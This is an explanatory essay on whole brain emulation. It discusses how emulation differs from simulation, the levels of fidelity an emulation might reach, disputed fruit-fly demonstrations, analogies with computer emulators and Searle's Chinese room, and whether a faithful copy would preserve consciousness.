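# Brain emulation and simulation: whether a faithful copy preserves the mind, and how that could be tested

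## What separates an emulation of a brain from a simulation of it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. Technicians would scan a particular brain in fine detail, and software would turn the scan into a model of that brain's cells and connections. A computer would run the model, which would carry on doing what the brain did. Popular writers call this "uploading". The idea appeared in science fiction for decades before Ralph Merkle gave it a careful technical analysis in 1989. Most later work starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which they drew up after a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers at Oxford.

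Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the most likely route to emulating a brain. High-resolution microscopes image the brain tissue, and software traces the neurons through the images and rebuilds them in three dimensions to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. This map doesn't show how each cell responds to its inputs, so modellers must infer that from known links between a cell's structure and its function, or from extra chemical stains, and fit whatever parameters remain. The scan destroys the brain because it must be cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. Nobody is close to doing this for a human. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, find complete synapse-level maps only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies,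 and the largest human sample is about a cubic millimetre.

Whether such a copy would have the mind of the original is disputed. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as what it is like to taste coffee. A system's substrate is the physical material and processes that realise it, such as neurons or silicon. Its causal organisation is the pattern of states and of cause and effect among its parts, including how they would respond if disturbed. Functionalism is the view that mental states depend on causal organisation and not on the substrate. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) explains that, if functionalism is right, different materials could in principle support the same conscious states, a possibility philosophers call multiple realisability. *Duplicating the Brain* summarises the critics' reply that an artificial system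 would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers, not just simulate them. Both sides therefore need to know how much of a brain's organisation a given model shares.

### Matching the outputs and matching the mechanism

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where it means using one program to imitate another program, or a piece of hardware, by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the term to brains. They use "simulation" for something that mimics outward results and "emulation" for something that mimics the internal causal dynamics, at some suitable level of description. They define the distinction precisely in a footnote.

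Take a target system with an internal state x that changes in steps. The next state depends on the current state and on an input I, and the output O depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

Here f is the update rule and g the readout rule. A model of the system has its own state X and its own two rules:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)), O(t) = G(X(t))

The model simulates the target if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the target only if F also equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of states, meaning that the states of the two systems can be paired so that, under the same input, paired states always lead to paired states. According to the footnote, the similarity of the outputs must also not come from the form of G, so a model with the wrong internal workings doesn't count just because its readout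 produces the right outputs.

(The footnote has a wrinkle. Its printed inequality limits the gap between the two systems' states, while the sentence around it speaks of outputs. Taken literally, the inequality would force every simulation to track the inside of its target, and emulation would have little left to add. The reading in terms of outputs is presumably the intended one.)

By this strict standard, nobody could copy a brain. In a chaotic system, even the smallest initial error grows until the model no longer tracks its target, and a network of just three neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, based on the fact that brains produce meaningful states despite their noise. If the model's errors stay below the brain's own noise level, its course is practically indistinguishable from one the original might have taken. An emulation may pass this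 test even if it makes different choices from the original within a week, provided the original's noise could also have led to those choices.

### A counter with four states

A simple counter with the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 illustrates the definition. At each step it receives an input I, either 0 or 1, and adds it to its state x. Adding 1 to 3 returns it to 0, so its update rule is (x + I) mod 4. It outputs only whether its state is odd or even.

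One candidate model is a single bit that flips whenever the input is 1. Another is a four-position dial that makes a quarter turn clockwise whenever the input is 1, and outputs "odd" when it points east or west.

| Input | Counter | Bit | Dial | Output of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | north | even |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | east | odd |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | south | even |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | south | even |
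| 1 | 3 | 1 | west | odd |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | north | even |

The bit will always agree with the counter, whatever the inputs, because each 1 flips the bit and switches the counter between odd and even. The bit is therefore a perfect simulation, but it can't be an emulation because its two states can't be paired one-to-one with the counter's four. The dial does emulate the counter, because each number pairs with one direction (0 with north, 1 with east, and so on) and every step matches. The definition doesn't depend on materials, so one machine can be electronic and the other brass.

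Changing the counter's state from 1 to 3 would not affect any later output. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma proposed treating two states as one whenever they would give the same outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs. Their rule merges 0 with 2 and 1 with 3, which leaves exactly the flipping bit. By this rule, the bit has lost nothing, because the other two states were never part of what the counter does.

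Kanai and Ma now think the rule is too weak for consciousness. It would also equate a brain with a lookup table that stores a response to every possible history of inputs, though many theories tie consciousness to inner workings that such a table lacks. They propose looking inside the system as well, at how a change to one part would alter the others. With an internal readout, the counter has four distinct states again. But this requires a choice of which internal readouts matter, which Kanai and Ma leave to theories of consciousness.

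If we give the counter a lamp that lights only at 0, the bit fails, because the lamp comes on after one more input of 1 from state 3 but after three from state 1. So a state may be hidden only because nobody has yet given the input that would reveal it, or because no possible input would. Brains have many states of the first kind, such as memories a person has never mentioned, and a model that omits them will sooner or later give the wrong answer. States that could never show in behaviour are harder to judge. An engineer can ignore them, but they may matter to somebody who wants to know whether the model feels anything.

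### Which properties are relevant?

In Sandberg and Bostrom's working definition, an emulation has all the "relevant properties" of its target and a simulation has only some. They call the question of which properties are relevant a crucial issue. For computers, they are usually the bits in memory and what the processor does with them, so an emulator can ignore the underlying electronics. But the answer depends on the emulator's purpose. To reproduce the result of a calculation, it can skip the original system's mathematical routines, but to reproduce an analogue video effect, it may need a detailed model of the circuits.

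Linssen and Koene argue that no real system has a single correct scale of description. They compare a statistical weather model, which extrapolates from the temperature and rain of previous days, with one that computes the currents of the atmosphere. Both may forecast tomorrow's weather equally well, but only the second has a level of detail that a modeller can refine, because its parts correspond to parts of the weather.

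Whether a model emulates a brain therefore depends on the level of description, so a claim of emulation is incomplete unless it specifies the level. A model might emulate a brain at the level of neurons by reproducing the brain's update rule for whole neurons, but only simulate the ion channels inside each neuron by matching their joint effect without reproducing their mechanism.

The one-to-one pairing is also too strict for any real computer to satisfy, because the host (the machine and software that run an emulation) has vastly more physical states than the guest (the system being emulated). *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) gives a formal definition that lets many host states stand for one guest state, as long as each leads to a host state that stands for the guest's correct next state.

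A machine that only writes down each input it receives can satisfy the looser definition. Let every list of inputs that adds up to 1, 5 or 9 stand for the counter's state 1, and treat the other states likewise. The machine now meets the definition, but whoever decodes the list does the counting. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* proposes to block such cases by limiting the time or memory that the encoding and decoding may use, though the limit would have to be tight for a sum this easy. Kanai and Ma add the requirement that the states in the pairing be real differences within the machine, which affect how it behaves when something disturbs it, and not groupings that an observer has picked. Where the computing happened hardly matters for practical purposes, but it matters a good deal for consciousness, since few people would accept that whether a machine has experiences depends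 on how somebody else reads its records.

### The diary and the walking fly

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction but state it more plainly, saying that an emulation behaves like the original "for the same underlying reasons". Their example of a mere simulation is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. It picks up the writer's style and opinions and can be very convincing, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none.

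The diary model fails because a diary contains far too little information to determine its writer's brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that even a recording of what a person senses and does over a lifetime would contain under 2×10^14 bits, while the brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths distributed among 10^22 possible connections. That is roughly two bits per synapse, and those bits would also have to specify which neurons each synapse joins. This is good evidence that recordings cannot determine a brain, but weaker evidence that they cannot determine a person, because nobody knows how many of those synaptic strengths make a difference that the person or her friends would notice.

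This confusion has already caused trouble. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that it said ran on a complete emulation of a fly's brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *The digital sphinx* responded with an experiment. It connected the connectome of a different animal, the worm *C. elegans*, to a simulated fly body through an interface with adjustable parameters, and trained the interface until the fly walked. The fly walked with the wrong animal's brain because training had fitted the interface, which is G in the 2008 footnote, to produce the right output.

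So a walking fly is very little evidence that a model of a fly's brain is producing the walk. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked Eon how its brain model could control the body when it seemed to lack any model of a spinal cord. Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed criteria of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Later fly demonstrations have the same weakness as the diary model. In one, a virtual fly plays a rhythm game. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that its creator admitted it was overtrained on a single track and could not handle others.

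A model can have the right kind of mechanism to count as an emulation but still get the details wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues list minimum criteria for calling a model an emulation, and treat its faithfulness to the original as a separate quantity to measure.

### Levels of success and levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of success criteria, which shows how much the single word "emulation" has to cover.

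| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of the whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between each low-level object in the scan and an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
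| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to the original brain's than to any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role; in the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the difference |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind that the original brain would have produced |
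| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the original person, or a surviving continuation |

The first three rows are milestones that fall short of an emulation. Level 5 is the first level at which the copy is of a particular individual.

A second scale, which the roadmap adapts from the workshop participant John Fiala, has eleven levels for how finely a model represents the brain, from coarsest to finest. Level 1 describes thinking in the manner of classic AI, level 2 treats brain regions as connected modules, and level 3 tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. Level 4 represents individual neurons that fire and synapses that change. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. The remaining levels add proteins and gene expression (7), the states of protein complexes (8), their distribution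 within the cell (9), the behaviour of single molecules (10) and quantum interactions (11). The coarse levels require more understanding, since a modeller must know what a brain region computes in order to replace it with something simpler, while the fine levels require more computing power and data.

In an informal poll, workshop participants generally settled on levels 4 to 6, though two had more hope for coarser models and two suspected that the first emulations, at least, would need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual, and that a full account of what neurons compute would probably need level 6 or deeper. Randal Koene, who also attended, took a similar view in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014). He thought it unlikely that anyone would have to map every protein or molecule throughout a brain, but expected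 researchers to study them closely in representative samples.

All this is the judgement of a small group of experts. They assumed that a suitable cut-off exists somewhere between atoms and the whole brain (the roadmap calls this scale separation), and later work has not established their judgement as a finding. Zanichelli and colleagues still count which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's central unresolved problems.

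### Behaving like the person, having experience, being the person

The last three rows of the ladder sound alike but have very different requirements. Level 6a concerns what other people can observe. Level 6b concerns whether the emulation has any experience, and of the right kind. Level 6c concerns whether the original person has survived. A diary model with enough extra material might pass for its author for a while, but few people would credit it with the author's experiences. An emulation could also be conscious and fail 6a, much as a patient with a brain injury may be fully conscious but unable to do her old job. If somebody ran two emulations from one scan, both might meet 6b, but it is hard to see how both could be the same person.

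Sandberg and Bostrom included these three levels for completeness but declined to examine them, citing the conceptual difficulties of consciousness. They thought it unclear how the levels relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve these three. They also use "person emulation" inconsistently. In one place it means a mind emulation of a particular mind, which implies experience, but in the table of criteria it is another name for level 6a, which does not imply it.

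Later writers have mostly left this gap open. Zanichelli and colleagues exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey. Linssen and Koene write that a running brain simulation would experience sensations and have a sense of identity, but they assume that emulation is feasible and leave objections about consciousness out of scope. Company announcements tend to mix different claims together. Eon Systems writes in its *Announcement* (2026) that a successful upload "should feel like you", which could mean that the upload seems like the original person to her friends, that it has her kind of experience, or that she wakes up as the upload.

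Asking the emulation may not help. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, asked whether an emulation could count as genuine revival. One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. That enthusiasm would be evidence for level 6a at most.

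Sandberg and Bostrom say that no level up to and including 6a depends on strong metaphysical assumptions, while 6b assumes multiple realisability. They think enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for that assumption. This seems hasty, because the apparent success would be at levels 5 and 6a, and a critic who holds that silicon cannot feel can also expect a faithful emulation to behave exactly like the original. The critic and the functionalist agree about an atom-for-atom duplicate of the brain, which Sandberg and Bostrom think would meet every criterion except possibly 6c. The critic and the functionalist disagree about whether experience survives in an emulation, which keeps some of the duplicate's organisation but replaces its material.

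## Is an emulated brain more like an emulated computer or a simulated storm?

Functionalists compare a brain emulation to old software running on a new computer. The software really runs, even though the new machine works differently inside. Critics compare the emulation to a weather model, which produces no actual rain. Both comparisons describe computers correctly, but the two sides disagree about which one fits a mind.

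### The operating-system argument

An operating system, such as Windows or Linux, manages a computer and runs other programs on it. People often run one operating system inside another, for example to use a Windows program on a Mac. The argument from this practice to minds has four steps:

1. When a host runs a guest operating system, the guest's programs really run and their sums are really done, even if the host works differently from the machine they were written for.
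2. A mind is what a brain runs, much as a program is what a computer runs.
3. A faithful emulation of a brain runs whatever the brain ran.
4. So an emulated brain really thinks.

In a paper for a 1997 NASA workshop, which Centauri Dreams quotes, the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that there is no difference between an emulation and the machine it emulates. He predicted that humans would reach the stars only as "virtual machines", and calculated that a 100-gram payload storing one bit per atom could carry 10,000 people, at 10^20 bits each.

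Step 1 is hard to deny. If a guest's spreadsheet adds 2 and 2 and gets 4, nobody would say that it only simulated the addition. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which readers of Centauri Dreams debated at length in the comments. One objected that programmers write software and then install it on a finished machine, whereas a mind grows along with its brain. Another replied that software isn't separate from its hardware either, because it is a pattern in the machine's physical state, and that copying it only requires recreating that pattern elsewhere.

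The reply seems right about patterns, since a pattern's history doesn't affect whether a second machine can have it too. But it depends on the assumption that a mind is a pattern of this kind, rather than something brain tissue does because of what it is made of.

### Virtualisation is the wrong comparison

Engineers can run one system inside another in two quite different ways, and confusing the two makes the argument look stronger than it is.

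In virtualisation, the guest's programs are written for the same kind of processor as the host's. A control program, the virtual machine monitor, divides the hardware among the guests but mostly lets their programs run directly on the processor. Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out the standard conditions for this in 1974. UMass lecture slides list them as equivalence, resource control and efficiency.

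Equivalence means that any program run under the monitor has the same effect as it would have had on the bare machine, with two exceptions. The guest may have less memory or fewer other resources, and its timing may differ because the monitor takes up some time and other guests may be using the same hardware. Efficiency means that the real processor executes the great majority of the guest's instructions with no software in between. This condition was designed to exclude emulators.

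Equivalence is easy to break. A typical processor of the period had a supervisor mode, with access to every instruction, and a more restricted user mode. The monitor keeps the guest in user mode, although the guest's operating system was written to run in supervisor mode. When the guest tries to change the mode or its share of memory, the processor has to "trap", which means that it stops and hands control to the monitor, which then produces the result the guest should have got. On the PDP-10, a computer made by DEC, one instruction switched the machine into user mode without trapping. If a guest used it, the monitor's record of the guest's mode would be wrong from then on. This instruction alone prevented the PDP-10 from supporting virtual machines.

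In emulation, the host's processor cannot execute the guest's instructions, so a program reads them one by one, works out what the original chip would have done, and updates a record of that chip's state. This makes the guest slow, according to the UMass slides, but it works well enough in practice. Apple has moved the Mac to a new family of processors several times, each time supplying software that let most old programs run on the new chips.

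| Arrangement | What the guest originally ran on | What carries out its steps now |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The same kind of processor as the host's | Mostly the host's processor, directly |
| Emulated computer | A different kind of processor | Software that works out what the old processor would have done |
| Emulated brain | Neurons | Software that works out what the neurons would have done |

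A brain emulation clearly belongs with emulated computers, because no ordinary chip does natively what a neuron does. The brain's counterpart to a virtual machine would be a second mind running on living neurons, so Tipler's travellers would be emulations, not virtual machines in the 1974 sense.

A critic who thinks neurons have special powers can accept every fact about virtual machines, because the same kind of chip does the same kind of work with or without the virtual machine monitor. An emulated computer is a fairer test, since a different kind of chip goes through different physical steps and still carries out the same computation.

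An emulated brain, like an emulated computer, can run slower than the original and still produce the same results. Tipler relied on this when he proposed slowing down a ship's computer so that a very long voyage would feel short to its emulated passengers. It can matter whether two signals reach a neuron within a few thousandths of a second of each other, but if the host computer slows everything by the same factor, those signals still arrive together by the emulation's own clock. Problems would arise only if a slowed brain had to interact with a body or a world running at normal speed.

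### How small errors show up in console emulators

No brain emulation would be exact, so it helps to know how inexact computer emulators behave. Fans who emulate old game consoles have a lot of experience with such emulators. One of the best accounts is *State of Emulation II* (2007), an essay on near.sh by the programmer known as byuu, who wrote bsnes, an emulator for the Super Nintendo (SNES), a 1990s console.

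Most SNES emulators of the time aimed to get popular games running by whatever means worked. If a game crashed because the emulated processor's timing was slightly off, the programmer might have the emulator recognise that game and speed up the processor for it. byuu refused to use such tricks and tried to copy the hardware itself. After nearly three years, bsnes ran every known commercial game, out of roughly 3,000, without any bug that its testers could find. (This left out the extra chips that some cartridges contained.)

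Even so, bsnes was not exact. A real SNES draws its picture one pixel at a time, while bsnes drew a whole line at once. Drawing by the pixel would have meant switching between the emulated processor and the emulated graphics chip over ten million times per second of play, and the switching alone would have taken a mid-range PC more than a second for each second of play. So bsnes had to pick one moment to draw each line, and a game that changed its graphics settings partway across the line could be displayed incorrectly. byuu chose the moment by hand. Drawing two clock cycles earlier broke *Battle Blaze*, and drawing four cycles later broke a different game.

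Another game, *Uniracers*, wrote to the console's sprite memory while the screen was being drawn, which the rules for programmers forbade. On a real SNES, the data always landed at the same address. Nobody knew why, so byuu hard-coded that address into the emulator and admitted this was a hack.

Almost all games ran perfectly despite these errors, but an occasional one broke because its programmers had relied on a detail that the emulator left out. Similarly, a brain emulation might converse normally for months and then fail in deep sleep, or under a drug, if that state depended on chemistry that the modellers had omitted.

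Brains may be harder to emulate than consoles in this respect. Nintendo's programmers had rules, and *Uniracers* was the only commercial game byuu knew to have broken this rule. Evolution had no such rules, so animals could come to depend on any quirk of their neurons that helped them survive, and this kind of dependence might be normal in brains.

On the other hand, brains tolerate many disturbances that would crash a console. A fever changes the rate of practically every chemical reaction in the brain, and the patient still recognises her children. Perhaps a small, uniform error in an emulation would impair the mind no more than a couple of drinks. I don't think the fever example settles much, though, because brains have had to cope with fevers for millions of years, and a model's errors may be of a kind that no brain has ever faced.

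Emulators also need more computing power as they become more accurate. near.sh describes UltraHLE, an emulator that was very fast but officially ran only two games. Giving up a little speed makes many more games work, but each later improvement slows the emulator more and fixes fewer games. byuu expected that drawing pixel by pixel would make bsnes about ten times as demanding without fixing a single game. Some of the slowness was by choice. According to *Emulation Accuracy* (2017), a post from the makers of the emulator mGBA, byuu's later emulator higan was slow largely because byuu preferred readable code that would serve as a record of how the console worked.

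Brain modellers may reach the same point, where finer detail takes far more computing power but changes nothing anyone can observe. Those who care only about behaviour will stop there. byuu carried on out of love for the hardware, and someone who cares whether the emulation has experiences might also have a reason to carry on.

If an inexact emulator makes a line flicker in *Super Mario Kart*, the player is still playing the game, not just looking at a picture of it. Inexactness alone is therefore no reason to call an emulated brain a depiction of thought.

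### Fires, storms and water pipes

The critics' best-known comparison comes from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A computer model of a fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a model of a rainstorm doesn't soak anyone, so Searle saw no reason to expect a model of understanding to understand anything. He was attacking "strong AI", the view that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought and are useful for studying it, as they are for studying the weather (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Chinese Room Argument*).

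Searle's main argument is a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding.

Researchers at Berkeley and MIT answered Searle with something close to a whole brain emulation. They argued that a program simulating every neuron firing at the synapses of a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. Searle replied by imagining that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up which valves to turn, and the answer comes out at the far end after all the right "firings". Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand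 Chinese, and absurd to say that the two together do. He added that the man could memorise the whole system, do all the firings in his head, and still not understand Chinese. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing, which he calls a "formal shadow", but leaves out the brain's power to cause mental states.

This directly attacks step 2 of the operating-system argument. Supporters of that argument like the fact that one program can run on many kinds of hardware, but Searle uses this fact against them. He argues that if the program can run on water pipes, which don't understand, then running it can't be what makes a brain understand. He adds that a brain runs any number of programs, and that even a stomach processes information under some description, so "what the brain runs" doesn't identify one particular program. Kanai and Ma's requirement that the states be real differences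 within the machine narrows the choice, but it may still leave more than one candidate.

Searle thought that a chemistry different from the brain's might also produce a mind. He compared this to asking whether anything besides chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

The water-pipe example depends on our intuition that such a system couldn't understand anything, but nobody can picture the system. With one valve for each of the 10^14 synapses, a man turning one valve a second would need about three million years to turn each valve once, so we learn little about the system by imagining a man with some taps.

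The man in Searle's example also interrupts the causal chain between the parts. In a brain, one neuron's firing acts on the next neuron, but in the example one valve affects another only because the man consults his book and turns the second one. If we removed him and let the water pressure in each pipe open the next valve, the machine's parts would act on one another in the pattern of the brain's synapses. "Shadow" would then no longer be a good word for the machine, though Searle would still deny that it understands.

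Searle grants a running program one causal power, the power to bring about the program's next stage. A functionalist can reply that in a brain emulation this power includes every way the state of one neuron affects another, and that Searle hasn't explained why a mind would need more. Searle can reply that nobody has explained why this would be enough. The dispute is then about functionalism itself, which Searle's water-pipe thought experiment doesn't help resolve.

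### Looking for the rain in the right place

Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), with a hostile commentary. The book also contains a dialogue by Hofstadter whose characters argue about a simulated hurricane. Their argument leads to the reply that Searle shouldn't expect a simulated storm to wet the computer room, because it should wet the simulated people who are out in it instead.

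Kanai and Ma argue that simulated water can play the role of water within its simulation, where it makes a virtual body float or sink and dissolves virtual salt. They distinguish duplicating a system, which means reproducing both its material and its organisation, from realising the same organisation in a different material. A brain emulation obviously doesn't duplicate a brain. They think the slogan "a simulation is not the real thing" is persuasive because people move from this obvious point to the disputed claim that the emulation lacks whatever organisation consciousness requires.

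The dry computer room is therefore no evidence that anything is missing inside the simulation. But a critic can agree that the simulated rain falls on simulated people and still insist that nobody in the simulation is wet. On this view, the simulation contains only numbers that represent wetness, and an emulated brain would likewise contain only numbers that represent pain. To answer this, the functionalist needs a way to tell which properties a simulation has and which it only represents.

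### Organisational invariants

David Chalmers defined the term "organisational invariant" in "A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition", which he wrote in 1993 and published in 2011. A property is an organisational invariant if any two systems with the same causal organisation either both have it or both lack it.

Most properties depend on more than a system's causal organisation. Flying does, because an aeroplane can keep the same organisation while it sits on the ground. Digestion does too. If a surgeon replaced a stomach bit by bit with metal parts that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Wetness requires a liquid. Addition, however, depends only on causal organisation, so any system with the right organisation adds, whatever its material. A simulation that reproduces a system's causal organisation will therefore have the properties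 that depend only on that organisation, and will only represent the others.

Both analogies sound convincing because their examples suit their conclusions. The examples in the operating-system argument are properties that are organisational invariants, while those in the storm objection are properties that aren't. Neither analogy is evidence about which kind of property consciousness is, because each assumes an answer. Chalmers argues separately that consciousness is an invariant, based on replacing neurons one at a time, but on biological theories of consciousness, it isn't. If it is, the formal result that a faithful copy keeps consciousness follows almost at once.

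The test helps narrow the dispute. Much of what we call thinking looks like addition, in that an emulated version gives a real result. A proof found by an emulated mathematician is still valid, and checkmate by an emulated chess player still ends the game. The operating-system argument therefore makes a fairly good case that an emulated brain would calculate, plan and solve problems. It makes a much weaker case that the brain would consciously experience doing so, and the use of "thinks" for both in step 4 obscures this difference.

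Rain may also be a poor example for the critic. We notice the absence of rain because rain affects things around it, but consciousness doesn't seem to depend on such effects, since a sleeper can dream vividly while barely moving. Searle's fire is a better example because heat is a condition of the burning material itself, and a simulated fire lacks that heat. If consciousness is a physical condition of living tissue, as heat is of burning wood, an emulation could copy everything the brain does and still not be conscious.

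### Computers have layers, and brains may not

The operating-system argument also relies on how computers are engineered. Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis in 2009, describes a computer as four layers. The top layer is the program. The second is the instruction set, the list of basic operations programmers use to write the program. The third is the processor, a physical object built to carry out those operations. The bottom layer consists of all the physical properties of the processor that make no difference to its work. The colour of a tape, for example, is irrelevant if the machine stores its symbols as magnetic marks, but it matters if the machine stores them as patches of colour.

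Each layer of a computer needs something beneath it, but that lower layer could be replaced with a different one. This is why emulation works so well for computers. Their designers decided what counts as a 1, so someone writing an emulator can look up what to copy and what to ignore.

Schulman points out that nobody designed the brain, so anyone who treats it as a computer has to fill in the layers by deciding what the mind's program is, what its basic operations are, which structure carries them out, and which physical properties a modeller can leave out. He was responding to reports of an IBM simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. The researchers had in effect assumed that the neuron is the basic unit, that only its electrical spikes matter, and that everything smaller is irrelevant, and Schulman complained that they gave no justification for this. Nobody knew whether errors in such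 a model would cancel out or build up into wildly different behaviour, as happens when a processor makes small but regular mistakes.

A physicist replied in the comments that a brain doesn't have to be a computer for a computer to simulate it. Engineers simulate jet engines, which aren't computers. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a similar idea, the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a computer can in principle calculate anything a physical system can compute. They also think modellers need a complete low-level description of the brain and the local rules by which its parts change, but don't need to know the mind's program, just as an emulator's author needs to understand the console but not the plots of the games.

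Treating brain emulation as the ordinary simulation of a physical object is a good answer to the charge that emulation is impossible without layers. However, a simulated jet engine produces no thrust, so this answer makes an emulated brain comparable to a simulated storm rather than an emulated operating system. Its defenders can still argue that consciousness is an organisational invariant, but they can't infer that from the fact that spreadsheets work on emulated computers.

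### Scale separation

Schulman's worry about errors depends on whether the brain has scale separation, as the 2008 workshop assumed. In a system with scale separation, a modeller can predict larger-scale events without tracking smaller-scale details. Sandberg and Bostrom give lasers and logic circuits as examples of such systems, and turbulence as a counterexample.

A laser contains an enormous number of atoms, but they emit light in step, so a few quantities, such as the intensity of the beam, describe what it does. In a logic circuit, each component treats any voltage within one range as a 0 and any voltage within another range as a 1, then sends out a clean signal, so small errors are removed at every step before they can add up. In turbulent water, eddies of all sizes affect one another, and a swirl too small for the model to include can later change the course of a large eddy, so there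 is no scale below which a modeller can safely ignore the details.

A laser's scale separation comes from physics, and nobody had to design its atoms to emit light in step. So the brain's lack of a designer doesn't show that it has no level at which a modeller could stop.

Neurons resemble logic circuits in that their spikes are close to all-or-nothing, so a neuron that barely reaches its threshold sends much the same signal as one that goes well past it. In *Misbehaving Machines*, Shores (2011) lists ways in which neurons differ from logic circuits. The interval between two spikes can take any value, as can the strength of a synapse and the threshold at which a neuron fires. Some research suggests that even the size of the signal varies by degrees. A small error in any of these could shift the time of a later spike, and the threshold would not correct that shift.

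If scale separation fails at the level of neurons, modellers could try a finer level, which would take more resources. If it fails at every level they have the resources to model, the emulation will drift away from the original. It might still preserve the person's memories and character, just as a weather model can get the climate right without being able to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next spring. But it is an open question whether memories and character are more like the climate or more like the rain on one day.

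### Does the brain need its noise?

Shores accepts that a mind could run on silicon. He doubts that a digital computer could run one, because it stores every quantity as discrete values, while many quantities in the brain are analogue and vary continuously.

The usual reply is the "argument from noise". An analogue device is never perfectly accurate, because heat and interference disturb its values. Once the digital steps are smaller than these disturbances, the digital version is at least as accurate as the analogue one. The same reasoning answers the claim, which Shores also cites, that analogue machines could compute things that no digital computer can. They would need infinitely precise values, which noise makes impossible.

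Shores answers with an "argument for noise". He cites work in which analogue noise helped neural networks learn, because small errors led them to try new connections. He also cites evidence that variation in neurons' responses helps the brain estimate probabilities. He concludes that continuous noise is necessary for whole brain emulation.

That doesn't follow, because the evidence suggests that noise is useful, and a digital computer can produce noise. Engineers routinely add random variation to digital neural networks during training, for much the reason that Shores gives. His conclusion holds only if the brain benefits from differences in its noise that are smaller than the noise itself, and he offers no evidence of that. His example of an audiophile who prefers analogue recordings has the same problem. If she can hear the difference, it must be large enough to survive the noise in her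 own ears and nerves, and a fine enough digital model could represent it.

Shores's second worry is that the brain's noise may be "wild", a term he takes from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. In wild randomness, extreme events happen far more often than a bell curve predicts, and one unusual event can have effects long afterwards. Shores doubts that a computer could easily reproduce it. But programmers can generate noise with such long-lasting effects, and audio engineers routinely do. Mandelbrot's extreme case also involves fluctuations of unlimited size, whereas a neuron's voltage stays within a range of less than a fifth of a volt.

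Even with the right kind of noise, a copy won't go through the original's sequence of random events, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard lets the two make different choices. Shores compares this to copying a slot machine. If the copy always gave the same results as the original, a gambler could use it to predict the original's next result, which would spoil the unpredictability essential to a slot machine. A copy with its own random results would be a proper slot machine, but its results would soon differ from the original's. Shores suspects that an emulated brain might diverge so far that it became a different person. That person would still have a mind, since he thinks minds can run on other materials.

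## Can the preservation of consciousness be deduced?

Nobody has observed an emulated human feeling anything, so people who expect one to be conscious have to deduce it. Their argument is a short syllogism:

1. Consciousness depends only on causal organisation, at some level of detail.
2. This emulation reproduces the brain's causal organisation at that level.
3. So this emulation has the same consciousness as the brain.

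The argument is valid. If O(X) is the organisation of a system X and C(X) is its consciousness, premise 1 amounts to C(X) = F(O(X)), where F is the same rule for every system. By premise 2, O(emulation) = O(brain), so C(emulation) = C(brain).

The level of detail has to be the same in both premises. If a team matches every neuron's firing, but experience also depends on the organisation of the ion channels inside neurons, it doesn't follow that the copy preserves consciousness. Copying too much detail is safer than copying too little, because a model that gets all the ion channels right should also get the neurons right.

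Researchers would test Premise 2 by probing the brain and the emulation and comparing the responses, though this may be extremely hard. The philosophical dispute is about Premise 1. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) defends the idea that minds arise from causal organisation as not implausible, "but neither is it obvious". For someone who rejects Premise 1, this argument gives no reason to think that emulations have experience, but it doesn't follow that they lack it.

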